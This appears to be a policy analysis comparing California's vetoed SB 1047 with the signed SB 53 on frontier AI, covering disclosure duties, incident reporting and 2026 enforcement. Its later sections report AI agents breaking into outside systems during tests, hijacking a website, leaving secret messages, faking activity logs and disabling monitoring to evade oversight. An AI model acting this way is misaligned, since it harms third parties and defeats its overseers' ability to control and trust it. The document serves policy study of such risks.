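The experts Newsom enlisted on the day of the veto became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Fei-Fei Li, who had criticised SB 1047, led it with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. They published their final report on 17 June 2025. Wiener had already introduced a new bill, SB 53, and in July he amended it to carry out many of the group's recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly one year after the veto.

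SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their own rules for managing catastrophic risk and to follow them. It does not require any particular safeguard before a developer trains a model.

### What the working group recommended

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill. It set out eight principles based on "trust but verify", meaning that companies should disclose how they manage risks and outsiders should be able to check. The reviewers of the March draft included Bengio and the law professor Lawrence Lessig, who had both signed a letter supporting SB 1047.

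Newsom had complained that SB 1047 did not rest on evidence, so it mattered what the group would accept as evidence. Besides past harms, Bommasani and colleagues wanted policymakers to use predictions, simulations, historical comparisons and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. On this view, a state may act on a danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

Some of the group's evidence came from the developers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the new bill, repeats two examples. Google had disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. OpenAI had written in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. This is close to the evidence about the trajectory of AI that Newsom had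 asked for, and it was public only because the companies chose to publish it.

That helps to explain why the group put so much weight on transparency. It compared AI companies with tobacco companies, which had concealed what they knew about smoking and lung cancer. But it also thought disclosure was not enough, because developers alone cannot find every risk in their models, and it called independent assessment "essential".

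None of the report's eight principles made safeguards a condition of starting a training run. The third came closest: early design choices are hard to reverse, so risks should be assessed in advance. A legislator could have used that principle to argue for SB 1047's duties before training, but Wiener drew mainly on the report's proposals on publication, incident reports and whistleblowers.

### What the companies said about the new bill

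Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company praised the bill for relying on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". It also argued that developers might otherwise cut back their safety programmes to compete, and that a legal requirement would hold them all to the same level of openness.

SB 53's limited enforcement before harm resembles what Anthropic proposed in July 2024, but the law leaves out the other half of that proposal, liability for a defective protocol after a catastrophe. Anthropic thought the bill should go further by requiring developers to give more detail about their tests and letting regulators update the rules.

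OpenAI instead asked California to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. It made this request in a letter to Newsom on 11 August, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), which did not mention SB 53 by name. In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned that a "patchwork of state rules" could slow innovation without improving safety.

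The request would have left California with little to enforce, because a company could have complied by signing a document elsewhere. The final law contains a much narrower version of the idea. California's Office of Emergency Services may let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's, but only if it is at least as strict. OpenAI did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

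Meta, which had opposed SB 1047, was milder about SB 53. A spokesman told TechCrunch in September 2025 that the bill was a step towards the balanced regulation the company wanted, though he said it could be improved.

In July, the California Chamber of Commerce and allied trade associations opposed SB 53 unless the legislature amended it. They objected to describing security measures "in detail", which they compared to a bank publishing the location of its cameras and the routines of its guards. The comparison was unfair, because the draft already allowed companies to redact such information. Still, the signed law omits "specific detail" and requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" each subject.

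### The eight duties compared

The table lists the eight paragraphs of SB 1047's section 22603(a) in order, with the nearest equivalent to each in the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the text that Newsom signed. The duties in the right-hand column apply to "large frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

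| | SB 1047, before training | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reasonable protections against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification | A published description of how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer |
| 2 | The capability for a prompt full shutdown | None |
| 3 | A written safety and security protocol with nine required contents | A written frontier AI framework covering ten subjects |
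| 4 | Staff follow the protocol as written, and senior people answer for this | The developer complies with its framework and describes its internal governance |
| 5 | Keep the full protocol while the model is available, plus five years | Keep any redacted information for five years |
| 6 | Review the protocol every year | Review the framework every year |
| 7 | Publish a redacted copy, send it to the Attorney General, and show that office the full text on request | Publish the framework and explain any redactions; the Attorney General has no right to the full text |
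| 8 | Reasonable care to take other appropriate measures | None |

The largest change that is easy to miss is in the first row. SB 1047 required a developer to have reasonable security, whereas SB 53 requires it to describe whatever security it has. The description does not have to cover misuse, and SB 53 does not mention advanced persistent threats. The word "unreleased" is also unclear. If a company sells access to a model but keeps the weights private, the law presumably covers those weights, since it refers to unreleased weights, not unreleased models.

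The shutdown duty disappeared in two steps. Wiener's July draft had no such duty, but he agreed to committee amendments that would have required developers to disclose whether they could promptly shut down the copies they controlled. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stressed that a developer could lawfully answer no. The signed law does not require this disclosure. A developer can leave shutdown out of its framework, but if it includes a shutdown plan as part of its incident response, it must follow that plan.

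SB 53's publication rules are stricter than SB 1047's in two small ways. A developer that redacts something must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can do so safely. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. But SB 53 gives the Attorney General no special right to read the redacted parts. The office may be able to obtain them through its general investigative powers, but that is slower than requesting them under SB 1047 would have been.

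SB 53 also dropped several parts of SB 1047 outside this list. It does not require operators of computing clusters to identify large customers or be able to shut down their machines, and it does not ban the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk. It also leaves out the yearly audits, although the July amendments would have restored them from 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow. Leaving out audits fits badly with the working group's report, because "trust but verify" depends on someone checking developers' claims. SB 53 requires large developers to describe their approach to using outside evaluators and to report how far evaluators were involved with each new model, but it does not require developers to use any.

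### What a developer with a weak framework could do

SB 1047 would have let a court decide that a developer's protocol fell short of reasonable care. Under SB 53, the court instead checks whether the developer followed the framework it wrote for itself.

In SB 53's findings, the statements of purpose at the start of the act, the legislature wrote that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but findings impose no duty.

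Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue writes an undemanding framework. It will consider a model dangerous only if the model can design and produce a biological weapon with no human help. It will keep the weights on password-protected servers, let its managers choose any safeguards case by case, and use no outside evaluators. If the document deals with all ten subjects, the company could probably do all of the following without breaking SB 53:

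- start a training run with no quick way to stop it;
- let hundreds of employees copy the weights;
- continue training after tests show that the model can help a novice make a weapon;
- release that model, once it has published a summary of the test results;
- loosen the framework in the middle of the run and publish the change, with a reason, up to 30 days later.

A company that promised little still could not hide the results, mislead the public about the danger, or ignore the promises it had made. It is also unclear how little a framework can contain. SB 53 penalizes companies that fail to publish a "compliant document", so a judge might decide that a single vague sentence on security does not describe an approach to it. A company with poor security could avoid that problem by describing it accurately.

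SB 53 also leaves other law in place. If someone used the released model to kill people, the victims' families could still sue the developer for negligence and would no doubt cite its framework in court. But they could sue only after the harm, while SB 1047's duties before training were meant to apply before any harm occurred.

Supporters reasonably reply that publication puts pressure on companies even if the law sets no minimum. Bommasani and colleagues expected a "race to the top" if developers had to disclose their safety measures and others verified them, because the public would notice a company that fell behind. A weak framework would also show the legislature where a stronger law was needed, whereas under a purely voluntary system the same company might publish nothing.

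How well this works depends on who is watching and what they can do about it. Customers who want a cheap and capable model may not care how the developer stores its weights. The law also gives companies a reason to be vague, because they can be fined for breaking a precise promise but not for making a weak one. SB 1047 had the same problem, but its requirement of reasonable care limited how little a company could promise. The Chamber's coalition worried instead that a published framework would tie developers to old safeguards after better ones had appeared, but this risk seems small because a company can rewrite its framework at any time.

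### Whether the law applies during training

SB 53 has no list of duties to meet "before beginning to initially train" a model. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* counts the requirements before training among the provisions the legislature dropped, and describes the new law as focused on deployment. That description fits most of the law, but the duty to have a framework can begin long before deployment.

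The reason is that the law's definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations to train it. If a company with enough revenue starts its first run of this size on 1 March, it becomes a large frontier developer that day. The law gives it no grace period to produce a framework, so it has to write one before the run starts. A company that has already trained such a model needs a framework at all times, including on the day it starts the next run.

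Two parts of the law support this reading. It refers to someone who has *initiated* the training of a frontier model, which would make little sense if a model could not count as one until late in the run. Its definition of catastrophic risk also covers risks from a model's "development" and "storage" as well as its use. A company might still argue that it does not yet have a frontier model two-fifths of the way through a run of 2 × 10^26 operations. The framework has to apply to the company's "frontier models", and the law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, while this model has so far been trained with only 8 × 10^25.

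The reference to what a developer intends also solves a problem that SB 1047 left open. A company that decides during a training run to extend it past the threshold becomes a frontier developer when it makes that decision, so it has not broken any duty it should have met months earlier.

Still, the company in the example needs only a written framework on 1 March. That framework might promise strong security once a test shows that the model has dangerous abilities, and very little before then. If a thief copies a checkpoint before the first test, the company may still have complied with its framework. SB 1047 would have required suitable protection and a working shutdown procedure from the first day.

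### Models that a company uses itself

SB 53 addresses developers' internal use of models more explicitly than SB 1047 did. The framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before using a model "extensively" internally. It must also cover the risk that a model used internally will get around the developer's oversight. The working group had warned that a capable system might learn to deceive its supervisors, and that companies therefore need oversight of internal testing as well as of what they release.

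A large developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do so every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule and informs the office in writing. SB 1047 would have required a statement soon after a model's first internal use, but yearly statements only for models in commercial or public use, or available for it. SB 53 could give the state much more regular information about models that stay inside the company.

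How much the office learns depends largely on the developer. The duty covers a summary of "any assessment", so a company that hasn't done an assessment has nothing to send, though its own framework may require it to do one. The law also does not define internal use. An engineer who writes software with an unreleased model is surely using it, but a company could argue that a model still in training or in a test environment is not yet in use.

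The signed law keeps these summaries confidential and exempts them from public records requests, whereas the July draft would have made developers publish their internal assessments. Secrecy makes sense for the details of a dangerous ability, but it also means that public pressure, on which much of SB 53 relies, is weakest for models that nobody outside the company can examine.

The office also has no stated power to act on the reports it receives. SB 53 lets a company report a serious risk and keep using the model internally, if the company's own framework allows this. SB 1047 would have barred a developer from using a model internally for ordinary work if the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

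### Which developers are covered

Both measures start from 10^26 operations, but they add different conditions.

SB 1047 also had a cost test, so falling chip prices could have exempted a training run of that size. SB 53 has no cost test, so it covers the run regardless of chip prices.

SB 53 also explicitly counts later training, including reinforcement learning, towards the threshold. This matters more as developers use a larger share of their computing for such training. SB 1047 probably counted it too, but readers had to infer that from the general wording.

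Under SB 53, a person who fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a frontier developer only if they use, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations of their own. This is much simpler than SB 1047's rules on derivatives and avoids their drafting mistake. But a company that used 5 × 10^25 operations to make a published model better at hacking has no duties under SB 53, whereas SB 1047 would have counted it as a developer if the work cost enough.

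The revenue condition is new. It applies to the combined revenue of the developer and its affiliates in the preceding calendar year. The July amendments set the figure at $100 million, and the final law raised it to $500 million. Revenue is a good measure of whether a developer can afford the paperwork, but a poor measure of whether it might build something dangerous. A start-up that has raised $3 billion from investors but sold nothing can train an enormous model without becoming a large developer. It must still publish a basic report about each new model and report critical safety incidents, but it doesn't need a framework. SB 1047 would have covered this start-up, because coverage under that bill depended on what a developer spent rather than what it earned.

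SB 53 covers only foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. It therefore places no duties on the developer of a very large weather model, which SB 1047 would have covered, or of a specialised model for designing viruses, whatever its size.

Newsom's first reason for vetoing SB 1047 was that it did not cover small, specialised models, yet a year later he signed SB 53, which does not cover them either. The Chamber's coalition had quoted his words against SB 53 in July. The legislature conceded in its findings that smaller developers might come to pose catastrophic risks and that it might then need another law. The gap may have seemed more tolerable in a law that requires less, but if so, it was never a sufficient reason for the veto.

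Only the legislature can change these thresholds. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year and consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them. The July draft would have let the Attorney General change the definition of a large developer by regulation. The Chamber's coalition objected to giving that office this power, and the final law omits it.

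### Fines without harm

A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it has no framework, breaks its own framework, makes a materially false statement or fails to report an incident. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

A $1 million penalty is small for these companies. At $64,000 an hour, it would pay for about 16 hours of the training run in the earlier example. It is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that only just meets the revenue condition. The July amendments would have allowed a penalty of up to $10 million for a repeated and knowing violation that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe.

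In one respect, though, SB 53 is tougher than the enrolled version of SB 1047. That version allowed fines only after certain harms or for an imminent risk, and SB 53 has no such condition. The careless company in the earlier example ignored the duties before training but harmed nobody. If it is a large developer, California can fine it for having no framework as soon as the run starts, but not for the missing shutdown procedure or the poor security, since neither breaks the law.

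SB 53 does not expressly let the Attorney General ask a court to halt a model's training. It provides for injunctions only to protect whistleblowers. The state might seek an injunction under California's general unfair competition law, which covers unlawful business practices, but a judge probably could not order the company to adopt safeguards that SB 53 does not require.

The penalty clause also applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under the act.

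### Incidents that no longer count

SB 1047 would have required developers to report any safety incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm within 72 hours. SB 53 allows 15 days, the period Anthropic asked for in 2024, and defines most incidents by the injury they have already caused.

| Event | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights, and nobody suffers an injury | Report, if the theft demonstrably increases the risk | No report |
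| A thief's use of the stolen model kills someone | Report; the theft alone may already have required one | Report |
| A model breaks into another company's computers during a test | Report, if this demonstrably increases the risk | Usually no report |
| Outside any test for deception, a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring | Report, if this demonstrably increases the risk | Report, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk |

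The first two rows matter most for the period before release. The July draft counted any theft of weights as an incident. The signed law counts a theft only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so the developer may not have to tell the state until months later, after someone has used the model to hurt people. A report that late is much less useful than an early one, which could have let the authorities look for the thieves or prepare for what they might do with the model.

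If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours, which is faster than SB 1047 required. But this rule applies only to events that meet the definition of a critical safety incident, which excludes a theft that has injured nobody.

The act's part on whistleblowers contains a second definition, under which a theft of weights also counts if it causes damage to or loss of property. Stolen weights are arguably lost property in themselves. But this definition only helps determine which employees the act protects, and does not extend what a company must report.

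SB 53 protects fewer whistleblowers than SB 1047 would have. Its special protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and leave out contractors. Any employee can still rely on California's general whistleblower law to report a violation of SB 53. But an engineer outside those roles who discovers that nobody can shut a model down has no violation to report unless the company promised a shutdown procedure in its framework.

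The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 is an example of the gap in the third row. The Next Web, citing Politico, reported that neither this attack nor similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta had triggered the law's disclosure rules. On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. Under the proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, defined as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information.

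Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 for one of its sponsors, found OpenAI's account of its earlier support for SB 53 "a little funny", but he welcomed the request. He wrote that the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers, and that hearing it from OpenAI helps.

OpenAI's definition concerns what a model does to other organisations, so it would have covered the attack on Hugging Face but not the theft of OpenAI's own weights by an outsider. The company also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development, to stop models from getting round internal controls. These protections would bring back part of the first duty in SB 1047, but they would guard against the model itself.

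## SB 53 in practice, and what other laws require before training

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires each large developer to follow a framework that the developer writes itself, so the law's effect on a training run depends on what the developer promised and whether anyone can tell when a promise is broken.

### What the companies promised

Anthropic was the first major developer to publish its plan for complying with SB 53, on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The plan explains how the company evaluates and reduces the risks of cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control over a model, and how it would respond to an incident.

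Anthropic wrote this document separately from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary policy it has had since 2023. OpenAI built its SB 53 framework on its existing Preparedness Framework. California can fine a company for breaking its SB 53 framework but not for breaking some other policy. The state can therefore enforce OpenAI's older promises, but it can enforce Anthropic's only where the new document repeats them.

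The companies' approaches to securing unreleased weights remain hard to compare because SB 53 sets no common scale for describing them. Two companies' descriptions can both comply without showing whose weights are harder to steal. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development only for models that reach the framework's highest level, Critical.

SB 53 does not require companies to have a rule for stopping a training run. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that, according to the Future of Life Institute's latest index of AI companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain red lines.

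SB 53's supporters expected disclosure to push companies towards stronger commitments, yet four of the largest developers loosened the most demanding one they had made. Competition probably explains more of this than the law does, and some of the changes may predate the law, but disclosure did not prevent them. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concluded that the law delivers only "disclosure of intentions", whereas managing catastrophic risk requires demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance.

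### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation that a company had broken its own framework came within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, then argued that the framework required extra safeguards for such a model, to guard against it deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it could do. The group said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

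OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It believed the model lacked this ability. But the company conceded the framework's wording was ambiguous, and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model. It had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its experts.

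Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047, wrote that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped the rankings for completing tasks autonomously. It also said that the company should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

The last point is the strongest, because SB 53 requires a company to comply with the framework it has published. The law excuses a misleading statement if it was reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. If the Midas Project read the text correctly, OpenAI still broke the law, though its honest belief in another reading might reduce the fine. If the clarification changed what the framework required, it was arguably a material modification. A company must publish a material modification and the reasons for it within 30 days,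 but nothing in the law makes the change apply to an earlier release.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law and would not confirm or deny any investigation. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought a breach would be "especially embarrassing" because a company can comply by adopting a plan of its choice and being honest about it.

The dispute also shows that such promises are hard to enforce. Whether OpenAI broke its framework depends partly on whether the model had long-range autonomy, and OpenAI itself ran the tests and chose the experts. Before SB 53 took effect, ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) pointed out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state would have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

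### Anthropic's new Responsible Scaling Policy

Under its original policy, Anthropic would stop training a model that needed safeguards the company did not yet have. A rewritten version took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped this commitment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

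The argument for the change is that a pause by one company achieves little if its rivals carry on. The careful company loses influence and customers, and another company builds the dangerous model a few months later. This argument is reasonable for a single company, but the change removes the promise when the public most needs it, because a company in a close race is under the greatest pressure to train without adequate safeguards. The same argument also supports a law that would make all the companies stop together. The new policy did not rule out pauses, and Anthropic paused some of its riskier work in August 2026.

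SB 53 placed few limits on Anthropic's rewrite of its voluntary policy. A company that materially changes its framework must publish a justification, but the law sets no standard for a good one, so citing pressure from competitors would be enough. Even this requirement may not have applied, because Anthropic kept its SB 53 framework separate from the voluntary policy. It arguably did apply, since the law defines a framework broadly, as a company's documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. Either way, the law's ban on materially misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk covers the voluntary policy.

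Under SB 1047, Anthropic might have had to defend the weaker policy in court as reasonable care.

### Which incidents the state had to hear about

In 2026, several companies' models reached computer systems outside the companies' control during training or testing. Most of these events fell outside SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, because three of its four categories require an injury or a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies this fourth category to the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face and finds each of the category's three conditions uncertain.

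1. The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, in July, public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August the research organisation METR reported that they had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. That makes this condition much easier to meet.
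2. The deception must happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED took this to exclude the test that OpenAI was running. But OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception, so Arnold and Llerena have the better reading when they say the condition was arguably met.
3. The deception must demonstrate a materially greater catastrophic risk. They thought this the hardest condition, because the attack injured nobody, did limited financial damage and was a long way from causing mass harm. On the other side, the law's definition of catastrophic risk names unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control. Some 700 agents cooperating in an attack that their developer did not notice is evidence about both.

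Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. METR published its findings on the faked logs about two weeks later. A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, but SB 53 does not specify whether new evidence about an old event restarts that period.

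SB 1047's definition was wider. An incident had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, and it had to do so in one of four ways:

- a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request;
- theft, escape or inadvertent release of the weights, or unauthorised access to them;
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorised use of a model to cause or materially enable critical harm.

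The table applies both definitions to five events. It assumes that the models were large and expensive enough for SB 1047 to cover them.

| Event in 2026 | Reportable under SB 53? | Reportable under SB 1047? | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face (July) | The state says no; the deception category makes it arguable | Probably: unrequested behaviour and a failure of controls | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
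| Anthropic's models break into three organisations during misconfigured tests (from April) | No, unless the models deceived Anthropic | Arguably, as a failure of controls | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's agents hijack a German website (May) | No, on the facts reported | Arguably, as unrequested behaviour | Reuters |
| An OpenAI agent in training contacts an outside chatbot (September) | Probably not | Doubtful, since it did little to raise the risk of critical harm | OpenAI |
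| Agents in use inside OpenAI suppress alerts and disable monitoring (disclosed in October) | The strongest candidate, if they used deception and the risk was high enough | Probably, as a failure of controls | OpenAI |

The last event is closest to SB 53's fourth category, because the agents were working inside the company, not in a test. California's Attorney General later cited it in court, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

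Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He is probably right, though the state would still have had to accept that an attack with modest damage increased the risk of mass casualties or a $500 million loss. The bill could also have led to an earlier report, but only if someone at OpenAI had recognised the early signals, because its 72-hour deadline ran from when a developer learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had been using one of the company's software tools as a makeshift message board, and that the company later admitted some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

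The Anthropic case shows the same limit. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) explains that the company found the three break-ins by reviewing its old tests after OpenAI's disclosure. Neither definition would have required Anthropic to report in April what it did not discover until July.

### What the state actually learned

Companies' reports to the Office of Emergency Services are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether any company filed one about these events. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". From January 2027, the office must produce a yearly summary of incidents, and the Attorney General must produce one of whistleblowers' reports, both anonymous and aggregated. If companies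 have followed the office's reading of the law, the first summary of incidents may leave out the year's best-known incidents.

A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Arnold and Llerena propose a narrower requirement, that companies report theft of a model or loss of control even when nobody is harmed, along with unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or security failures. They point out that a company must currently know that an event shows deception and greater risk before it has to report it, although the purpose of a report is to help people find that out.

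They also think the reports contain too little detail. SB 53 requires the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use. From that, the state would not learn how hard the test environment was to escape, how long the company took to notice, or whether the company had seen similar behaviour before.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends the law as a first step that produces evidence for later policy. So far, most of the evidence about incidents has come from other sources: the company that was attacked, voluntary disclosures, journalists, and outside researchers to whom OpenAI gave access on its own terms. Those researchers could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had investigated or repaired its failures.

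The state learned more by demanding answers. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena around the start of October. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the state's complaint as described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Not all of these incidents were cyberattacks.

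### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, in the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites older California laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53's penalty section.

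The unfair competition claim is that OpenAI misled people about how safely it developed and tested its models, and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The nuisance claim is that unsafe training and testing endanger a considerable number of people. The state wants a court to order safer practices, make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose a $2,500 penalty on each defendant for each violation.

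If a court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would come to

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That is trivial for OpenAI, although a court could count violations differently, for instance by the number of people misled. The request for an order matters more, because SB 53 gives the state no express power to make a company change how it trains a model, but a judge who finds a public nuisance can order the company to end it. The lawsuit therefore seeks, through general law and after an attack, some of what SB 1047 would have required before training.

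OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. This is a fair objection to the state's choice of defendant, but it does not answer the claim that OpenAI described its controls inaccurately. The nuisance claim may be harder to win. The state has to show that the harm outweighs the social value of the activity, and developers learn what their models can do by testing them with the usual safeguards switched off. The state's stronger argument is that OpenAI ran such tests in a flawed environment with too little oversight, and missed weeks of warnings. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

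### What the European Union requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to SB 1047's cybersecurity duty. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses systemic risk. The company behind such a model must provide adequate cybersecurity protection for the model and its physical infrastructure. The company must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from developing the model, and report serious incidents.

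These duties can apply during training. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, and the Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run. But the Act also exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. The early duties and the exemption are consistent if the company later sells the model in Europe. If the model stays inside the company, the Act may not apply at all, including its requirement to protect the model against theft.

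The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, is more specific. Signatories must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including at least insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. SB 1047 did not require such a statement. However, signatories can phase in their protections as a model becomes more capable, and they have four weeks after notifying the Commission to finish their safety framework. A company that decided the size of a 90-day training run only on the day it began could take two weeks to notify the Commission and four more to finish the framework, when the run would be nearly half over.

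The code also sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft or escape of a model's weights. Neither the Act nor the code requires a full shutdown capability before training starts.

### New York, Illinois and California's audit laws

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which reused much of SB 1047's language. This version would have required large developers to have a written safety protocol and appropriate safeguards before deploying a model, and barred them from deploying one that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers could still have started training without meeting these requirements. The legislature and the governor then agreed on amendments that replaced most of the text with rules modelled on SB 53 but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The law takes effect in January 2027.

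Illinois followed the same model in SB 315. According to Tam, in *United States*, it adds yearly independent audits of compliance from 2028. The audits could catch a company that breaks its own promises, which SB 53 does little to ensure, but they would be less useful against a company that promises very little. Arnold and Llerena note that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, so the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed exists in all three states.

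California enacted two more laws in 2026, and neither requires a safeguard before training. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) summarises both. SB 813 creates a class of state-approved auditors whom developers can choose to hire. If someone later sued a developer over harm from its AI, an audit would be relevant but not conclusive. The state has until 1 May 2027 to set the criteria for approving auditors. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state from 2029 and meet independence standards, but developers do not have to hire one.

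The proposals Newsom published on 18 November 2026 would go much further. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), they would have:

- the state set minimum standards for all AI companies;
- independent bodies test and verify models at every stage, including training;
- companies develop verified protocols for containing and shutting down their models;
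- the state able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
- the state able to limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

The third proposal revives the shutdown duty in the bill Newsom vetoed. The fourth goes further than that bill, under which the state would have had to go to court. The proposals remain recommendations. Moses explains that California laws ordinarily take effect the January after they pass, so a bill passed in 2027 would normally apply from 2028. Taking effect sooner would require a two-thirds vote or some special procedure. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign such a bill.

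### The federal effort to displace state law

Federal law could also override any new California duty. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. In 2025 Congress considered blocking state AI laws, but the Senate rejected the proposal 99 to 1 in July. President Trump then signed an executive order against state AI regulation, and the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state laws, including California's, in court.

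An executive order cannot repeal a state law. To override one, the administration has to persuade a court that it conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute, or persuade Congress to pass a new statute. Congress has not passed a general AI safety law that California's could conflict with. The accord that the leading companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary, and the bills in Congress that would require audits, incident reports or ways to suspend dangerous systems have not passed.

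The effect of a federal law would therefore depend on whether Congress set a minimum that states may exceed or a maximum. If Congress adopted SB 53's rules as a maximum, California could not add a shutdown duty or a security standard of its own, which is why ARI opposed using SB 53 as the national standard. ARI quoted Newsom, who had signed SB 53, as saying that it "does a little, not enough".

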